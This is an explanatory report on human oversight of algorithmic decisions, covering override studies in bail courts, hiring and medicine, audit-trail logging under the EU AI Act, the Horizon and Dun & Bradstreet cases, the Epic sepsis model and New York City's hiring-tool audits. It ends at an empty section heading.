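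The best field evidence on overrides comes from American bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. The city's 62 judges overrode 54% of detention recommendations and 12% of release recommendations, or 18% overall.

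These overrides are hard to evaluate because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than a strict judge who is equally good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same level of leniency. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

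To estimate the algorithm's results, the researchers used the fact that cases reached judges almost at random. When a judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, they could observe how defendants in that group behaved. Where no judge released everyone, they extrapolated from the pattern across judges.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 10% of judges beat the algorithm and the rest did worse. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

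The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their use of information that the algorithm lacked seems to distinguish them. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

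A court could not simply limit overrides to the best 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who can examine the patient may have better grounds for an override.

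*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested what happens when judges see a risk score. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a score with a recommendation for or against cash bail, in a random half of the cases. The researchers also calculated the recommendation for the other half, to see how often judges agreed with it without seeing it.

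Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 76% when they saw it, but their decisions did not become detectably more accurate. When shown the score, they still declined to impose cash bail in 162 of the 335 cases where it recommended doing so. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on judges' decisions, though it found hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

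According to Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of Dane County, following the score in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges. This and Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges' overrides do harm can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold leniency constant and test who is better at ranking defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis also counts the harm of recommendations that are too strict, and the score often led to a recommendation of cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A judge can therefore improve on a harsh threshold without predicting who will reoffend any better than the software does.

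The wider research does not settle whether overrides help in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of work on risk scores in criminal justice, found little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse. It also concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, so Kentucky's much larger response to its recommendation is not typical.

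### Reviewers and a discriminatory system

Reviewers cannot detect some errors from a single case. For example, a reviewer who sees one rejected woman cannot tell whether the system disadvantages women in general. Researchers at the European Commission's research centre removed this difficulty in an experiment by telling reviewers about the bias in advance.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose did well.

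One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women, but with the discriminatory AI they became biased against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, so their overrides introduced some of their own bias.

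Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. The AI's bias still affected their decisions because they did not direct their overrides at the discriminatory recommendations. A deployer that looked only at the high override rate might have concluded that oversight was working.

The incentives help explain this. Participants earned money by choosing strong performers, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe this role conflict in their hiring example, where the manager told to find the best candidates must also correct unfairness. Giving the two jobs to different people might help, though the experiment did not test this.

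### When the system is better than the expert

The case for override is weakest where the software clearly outperforms the reviewer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

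If those physicians had reviewed the system's diagnoses and substituted their own whenever they disagreed, accuracy on the hard cases would have fallen from 83% to 36%. To reduce errors, they would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to reject a right one. Correcting a diagnosis is also harder than the two-option rule suggests, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

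With a system like this, disagreement alone is a poor reason to override. A doctor has better reason to do so if the system used a misfiled test, the patient mentioned a symptom missing from the record, or the patient does not want the treatment. The doctor can also order another test instead of choosing between two opinions. Simulated cases probably contain fewer faulty records than real wards do, so they may understate how often such reasons arise.

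Systemic oversight remains useful even if no doctor can do better than the system on a single case. A hospital team that compares 5,000 diagnoses with what later happened to the patients might discover that the system performs badly for pregnant women, and could then restrict its use for that group. Doctors will still need enough skill to notice odd results, and long reliance on the system may erode that skill.

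Most risk scores in criminal courts are far weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the standard measure of how well a score ranks people by risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These tools make many mistakes, but Angelova and colleagues found that most judges could not tell which recommendations were mistaken. The deployer therefore also needs to know how the reviewer performs, because low software accuracy does not justify override by itself.

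### Does human oversight legitimise faulty tools?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

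Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what policies requiring human review expect of them. They often accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of how an algorithm works have not reliably helped. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. If review does not catch the errors, a promise of review reassures the public without making the tool safer, and it lets an agency adopt software it would not trust to decide alone.

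Promising human review can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limits. Green argues that the people who chose the software can take credit when it works and leave frontline staff to answer for its failures.

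Some guidance warns that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers hardly ever disagree with the software. Green objects that requiring more overrides will not fix a bad tool. The requirement would also make decisions worse when the tool is good. If reviewers had to reject 5% of the recommendations from a system that is right 99% of the time, at least four in five of those rejections would be mistakes.

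Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public would then review the explanation and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. An agency that cannot make an algorithm good enough should not use it.

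Some evidence favors reviewers. Green cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many erroneous risk scores. Reviewers who perform poorly on average can also be valuable if they prevent rare, disastrous errors. The break-even rule would count this benefit if the deployer weighted those errors by the harm they cause.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford who later co-wrote the framework by Gaube and colleagues, accepts that overseers are unreliable but proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they lack competence or have bad incentives. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Laux points out that democracies treat their officials in the same way, with rules that limit the damage when officials are unwise or dishonest. A welfare agency might, for instance, have a second person recheck a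 sample of each caseworker's decisions, including those in which the caseworker agreed with the software.

Sterz and colleagues add that many reviewers fail because their employers have designed their jobs badly. People work better when their work is varied, clearly matters, leaves them some discretion and gives them feedback. Reviewers whose jobs lack these qualities may stop checking outputs or override them just to feel needed.

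Green, like Laux and Sterz et al., does not want to leave decisions to algorithms. Their main disagreement is about timing. Green wants evidence that reviewers can do the job before an agency adopts the tool, while Laux and Sterz et al. concentrate on making reviewers able to do it. Green's approach seems safer for courts and hospitals. A deployer could estimate *e*, *d* and *f* in a pilot, and would find it hard to defend human review as a safeguard without having tried to measure how well it works.

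### Remedies for over-reliance

Making reviewers more suspicious is easy, but it does not help much if they reject right and wrong advice alike. A useful remedy has to help them catch enough additional wrong advice to make up for any additional right advice they reject.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light based on the average judgement of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence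 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is promising, but the overall score does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or did both. The rating also gave them what was in effect a second opinion from three models, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that they became less biased. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases. On a ward where only one recommendation in a hundred was wrong, most red warnings would be false alarms even if the warning system were fairly good, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

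**Deciding first.** A reviewer who sees a high risk score tends to notice facts that support it. Sterz and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to form their own view before the advice appears, or at least to think about the case for a while. This seems to reduce the advice's influence, though people like systems that require it less. It also gives the deployer a record of first judgements. But a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may reject good advice, which is a serious drawback when the system is much more accurate than the doctor. Deciding first is also impossible when an alert interrupts the doctor to raise a problem nobody was considering.

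Warnings alone have a poor record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system, and the physicians in Pakistan made errors after a 20-hour course. According to Sterz and colleagues, training that exposes people to actual system errors has better support because it helps them recognise similar errors later.

A deployer could also slip known errors into a reviewer's normal queue and withdraw them before they affect anyone. This would measure the detection rate directly, which ordinary records rarely allow. If reviewers catch about 30% of errors, the hospital would need about 80 planted ones to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. It should use old or invented cases, because letting a planted error reach a real patient would be indefensible. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also be more watchful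 than usual, so the test could overstate how many errors they normally catch.

An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive, depending on its format. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of work by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), reports that radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors. Deployers should therefore test an explanation on their own reviewers before relying on it.

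Reviewers need protected time to improve decisions, because someone with a few seconds per case can check very little. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding staff for accepting outputs quickly. Giving every reviewer more time is expensive, so it may be better to review fewer cases properly.

Suppose the hospital has 50 hours for review, or three minutes for each of its 1,000 recommendations. If the software can identify the 200 recommendations about which it is least certain, doctors can spend 15 minutes on each of those instead. Suppose also that this group contains 60 of the 100 errors. Even if the extra time does not help and doctors still catch 30% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct recommendations, they would remove 18 errors and add seven. The total would fall from 100 to 89, whereas reviewing everything raised it to 115. This calculation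 assumes that uncertain cases are no harder to judge, which may be optimistic. Selective review also leaves 800 recommendations unreviewed, including 40 wrong ones, which may be illegal or unacceptable to patients.

Sterz and colleagues describe a related method that gives the reviewer a short list of possible answers. The software builds the list so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, that answer takes effect. Otherwise, the reviewer chooses from the list. On some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting the reviewer choose freely.

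A reviewer who has to file a report after every override, but not after accepting advice, has an incentive to accept. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have trouble justifying an override. Kentucky's judges faced a mild version of this imbalance. But people may pay closer attention when they expect to explain their decisions, so removing the requirement altogether could make reviews less careful. A fairer rule would require reasons in a random sample of cases, whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the recommendation.

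Freedom to override will not help reviewers who cannot tell good advice from bad. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues already had wide discretion, and most of them used it badly. A lack of feedback may be part of the problem. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never learned whether their own decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A hospital could send doctors a monthly list of their overrides with the eventual diagnoses, but a bail court could report outcomes only for the people it released.

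## Audit trails: recording the advice and what was done with it

An audit trail is a record from which someone can later reconstruct what the system recommended, what the reviewer did and why. A hospital, for example, can send doctors a list of their overrides only if its software recorded them. Software can easily log its own inputs and outputs, but the reviewer's actions and reasons are harder to record, and deployers often leave them out.

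### One entry in the log

Suppose the sepsis software flags a man two days after a hip operation. The hospital has set up the alert in two steps, so the doctor first marks sepsis as likely or unlikely and only then sees the score and the advice. A full entry for this invented case might look like this:

| Field | What the entry holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Pulse 112, temperature 38.3°C, blood pressure 104/62, white cell count 14.8, with the time of each reading | Did the software have the right facts about the right patient? |
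| Model version | Version 4.2, alert threshold 60 | Which software produced the score, and could someone run it again? |
| Recommendation and confidence | Score 66, likely range 52 to 79, "start antibiotics" | What did the software advise, and how firmly? |
| Screen | Red banner with the score and the advice, but no range | What did the doctor see? |
| First judgement | "Unlikely", 02:14 | What did the doctor think before the advice? |
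| Time spent | 9 seconds from advice to decision | Was there time for a real check? |
| Final decision | Antibiotics ordered, 02:15, Dr Ellis | Who decided, and did they follow the advice? |
| Reason for override | Blank, because the doctor accepted | Why did the doctor depart from the advice? |
| Later outcome | Blood cultures negative, chart review finds ordinary inflammation | Was the advice right? |

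Dr Ellis had the right answer and gave it up nine seconds after seeing the software's wrong one. The entry also supports a partial defence of Dr Ellis, since the software's own range extended well below the alert threshold and whoever designed the screen left that range off it. The nine-second gap is weaker evidence against Dr Ellis than it seems, because the doctor may have examined the patient before opening the alert.

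Without the doctor's fields, the entry records only a false alarm, so it can't show whether the doctor over-relied on the software. The final decision would show that Dr Ellis accepted wrong advice, but the first judgement is also needed to show that the advice changed the doctor's mind. A clearer screen might help doctors who abandon a correct view because of the software's advice, but would probably do little for those who had already made the same mistake as the software.

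*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* calls this kind of omission the "interaction-trace gap". It argues that current logs mainly record inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, although many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes also recording each point where a person was meant to exercise oversight, each handover of authority and who owned the final decision. So far the only support for the proposal is an invented hiring process and one public court case, so nobody knows yet whether busy staff would fill in the extra fields.

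A log of alerts also misses errors of omission. The woman whose score of 54 triggered no alert would have no entry unless the hospital kept every score. At one score every fifteen minutes, that is 96 a day for each patient, or 38,400 a day in a hospital with 400 beds.

### Making changes visible

After a death, someone at the hospital may be tempted to change a 66 in the record to a 56. A common defence uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. A good hash function makes it impractical to find a second text with the same hash.

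Each entry in the log carries the hash of the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 1 has the hash a91f (real hashes are much longer). Entry 2 contains a91f, and entry 3 contains entry 2's hash, 7c02. If someone alters entry 1, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 2. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

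But the hospital runs the server, so it could recalculate every later hash and produce a new chain with no visible break. To guard against this, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, perhaps a regulator, at fixed times. This checkpoint is one short string that reveals nothing about any patient. If the hospital later rewrites an entry from before the checkpoint, the new chain will not produce the hash the regulator holds. With a checkpoint every midnight, the hospital could still alter the 02:15 entry undetected for almost 22 hours. Hourly checkpoints would cut that to 45 minutes.

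A matching chain shows that the entries existed by the time of the checkpoint and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were true. The log may include a temperature from a thermometer that read low, or an "unlikely" that Dr Ellis ticked without thinking. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, or prove that Dr Ellis rather than a colleague was using Dr Ellis's account. If someone destroyed the whole log, the regulator's hash would prove that it had existed, but nobody could recover its contents from the hash.

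Corrections and later outcomes have to be new entries that refer back to the old ones. This is an advantage here because readers can see what the hospital believed at each date.

### Who has to keep the records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant for spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and helping deployers monitor it in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where the log must include at least the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

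So the Act expressly requires the reviewer's identity in a face-recognition log but not in a sepsis log. Even for face recognition, this minimum does not include the reviewer's first judgement or reasons.

Article 19 requires designers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 puts a matching duty on deployers. Both duties start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. If the sepsis software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the scores while the doctor's decision is stored in a separate hospital record system. The decision may then fall outside both duties, because the sepsis software did not generate it. A hospital that wants scores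 and decisions kept together should write that into the purchase contract.

Deployers must also show that they have arranged the human oversight Article 26 requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof. It says the evidence should name a reviewer, state what that person may decide and what should prompt them to step in, and record what happened when the system went wrong.

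### Who may see them: the case of the €10 phone contract

None of those three articles gives an affected person a right to read the log. EU data protection law does give people access to data about themselves, and an Austrian case shows how far that access extends when a company claims trade secrecy.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score and other information that showed she had very good credit. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act.

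CK went to another court, in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

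The Vienna court referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that counted against her.

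The judges ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

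This arrangement is sensible because an official can compare the company's explanation with its records, which CK cannot do. But it works only if those records still exist. To say how a different income or address would have changed a score, the agency needs the same version of the model and the original inputs. More than five years passed between the first court ruling and the final order, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might have been unable to rerun the calculation.

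The right to an explanation in CK's case applied to a decision that software made alone. It might not cover the sepsis alert, because a doctor was involved, but the patient could still ask for the data held about her, including the score of 54.

### Horizon: when the accuser holds the records

Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, gave no advice, but when it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office treated that as grounds for prosecuting the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, from 2000 until autumn 2013 the Post Office brought prosecutions in England and Wales that used Horizon data to prove that losses were real, and it said only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain them. Many of the losses did not exist. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts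 the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000.

The Post Office was the alleged victim and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to the system. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. Parliament repealed the section, and courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office itself had argued for the repeal. A defendant could in theory supply evidence that the computer was faulty, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is rarely available to someone without access to the system.

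Hash chains would have solved only part of this. The High Court found in 2019 that staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could insert transactions into branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Outside checkpoints could have helped show when such entries appeared. But where a software fault had recorded a false shortfall, the chain would have shown only that the figure hadn't been changed since. The defendants needed the error reports and an independent expert with access to the system.

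Records can also disappear entirely. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a floppy-disk program called Capture. When Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, first raised possible wrongful convictions based on Capture, the Post Office said it had no information about the program, and campaigners had to piece together its history from people who came forward. Beamish gave this account in a March 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

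The peers were debating an amendment to abolish the presumption. Under the amendment, computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The minister had worried in earlier meetings about how much evidence now comes from computers. That is a fair concern, since few trials could proceed if prosecutors had to prove that every phone bill was reliable. The amendment largely meets it by requiring proof only for contested evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

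The sponsor withdrew the amendment after the minister engaged with the campaigners, and Arbuthnot had the impression that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The presumption therefore survived, almost a year after the UK government's call for evidence on the subject, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), had closed. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how a person could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it. Any new rule will have to address this problem, whatever happens to the presumption.

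### What logging costs

A complete sepsis log duplicates thousands of medical records and makes them available to people who have no part in treating the patients. Keeping it for years helps patients who sue, but it also increases the amount of data that could be stolen. The hospital can reduce this conflict by storing the medical details separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. Each hash is computed from the details plus a random string, so that nobody can discover the details by testing guesses. The hospital can then delete the details and the random string without breaking the chain.

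Managers can also use the log to monitor staff. Once they can see that Dr Ellis took nine seconds, they can rank doctors by speed or by agreement with the software. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, and a permanent record with their name on it gives them more reason to hold back. A hospital could show managers only ward totals and open named entries after an incident, but totals could hide a single doctor who accepts all the software's advice.

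People who expect blame tend to write records that protect themselves. If the form requires a reason, many will choose "clinical judgement" from the menu, much as Kentucky's judges could give "flight risk" as a sufficient reason. If managers object to nine-second decisions, doctors can leave the alert open while they do something else. The fields most useful for studying reliance are also the easiest to fill in carelessly, so the hospital has some reason to include only a few and to promise not to use them for discipline.

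Then somebody has to read the log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* explains that a log of a model's outputs can help engineers find the inputs that cause bad behaviour and detect drift. No hospital will review 38,400 scores a day by hand, but software can detect sudden changes in them. To check how doctors responded to the advice, a clinician could read 100 entries a month, half of them cases where the doctor accepted it. At three minutes each, that would take five hours. Outside auditors could start from the same entries.

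## Independent audits: testing the system from outside

In an audit, someone who did not build a system examines it against a stated standard. The sepsis log would give an auditor a good start, since it pairs the software's advice with what the doctor did and what the patient turned out to have. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a standard that the system could fail. Nobody can test whether the software is "safe", but an auditor can test whether it flags at least 60% of patients with sepsis before a doctor suspects it.
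2. Obtain access to the system, through a contract, a legal order or whatever the public can reach.
3. Sample cases. A group that makes up 2% of patients supplies about 20 people to a random sample of 1,000, and perhaps one or two of them will have sepsis. The auditor has to draw extra cases from small groups or admit that the results don't cover them.
4. Measure errors, overall and by group. An error rate of 5% could mean 4% for 900 patients and 14% for the other 100.
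5. Report the method along with the results, to someone who can act on them.
6. Check the repair on fresh cases, because a fix for one group can create errors in another.

### Who arranges the audit, and what the auditor sees

In an internal audit, the designer or deployer tests the system using its own staff from outside the team that built it. They can see almost everything and can stop a bad release, but they answer to managers who may want the release to go ahead. A designer can also pay an outside firm, which brings a new perspective, but the designer still chooses the questions and may keep the answers private. A regulator that orders an audit can compel both access and publication, if it has the staff to read the results.

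Researchers and journalists sometimes test a system without the designer's consent. They might send a CV-ranking tool 500 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The designer can't suppress the result, but the invented applicants may not resemble real ones.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit cases and read the scores | Errors on test cases, and whether changing one detail changes the score |
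| Data | Compare past scores with what happened | Errors on real people, by group, and gaps in the records |
| Model | Inspect the inputs and their weights | An input that should not count, such as a treatment the doctor has already ordered |
| Staff | Interview and watch the people who use the system | Time per case, local workarounds, and whether anyone reads the score |

Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to a system's outputs alone as the minimum for an audit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues say that a rigorous audit needs more. These positions are compatible, since an audit can meet the minimum without being rigorous. But even full access to a model would not show an auditor how doctors respond to it.

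### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test on patients other than those the designer had used.

*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports an AUC of 0.63 for the sepsis model. The AUC, also used earlier for pretrial risk scores, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If 70 of 1,000 hospital patients developed sepsis, the model would flag about 190 patients, 23 of them correctly, and miss 47 cases.

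These results were worse than earlier reports had suggested. Other outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) offer some likely reasons. The first model used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. Tests had also compared its scores with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. A model that suits one hospital's patients also may not suit another's.

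In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
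| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were about right. Accuracy differed between patient groups mainly where sepsis rates also differed. But each hospital needs its own test because the right threshold varies between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than the intended 60% of cases.

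The last row overstates the model's performance. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%.

Nobody had to act on the 2021 findings. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new model. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

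### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City went further with hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

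The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool advances 80 of 200 men (40%) and 28 of 100 women (28%), the impact ratio for women is 0.28/0.40, or 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law does not stop an employer from using a tool after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

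For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss bias among the top-ranked applicants, who may be the only ones a recruiter considers. Suppose a tool ranks 200 men and 200 women, and 104 men and 96 women land in the top half. The impact ratio for women is 96/104, or 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, and 22 of those come from men, the ratio among applicants whose applications are read is 8/22, or 0.36.

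### Why so few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two companies could use the same ranking tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its recruiters' use of the tool.

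A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool outside the law, has never heard of the law, or has an audit it would rather not show anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders cannot tell whether silence is legal. (The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for, say, warehouse work.)

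Employers also have a good reason to withhold audits. An audit with an impact ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue, and such a case may cost far more than the city's fines. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it, so published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

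Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered 116 audits published by November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The share of ratios below 0.8 could be 28% if the missing applicants resembled the rest, or 70% in the worst case, where they all belonged to whichever group was being tested.

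Some audits barely tested the tool. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and about 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to show equal treatment of every group, whatever the real tool does.

### What the State Comptroller found

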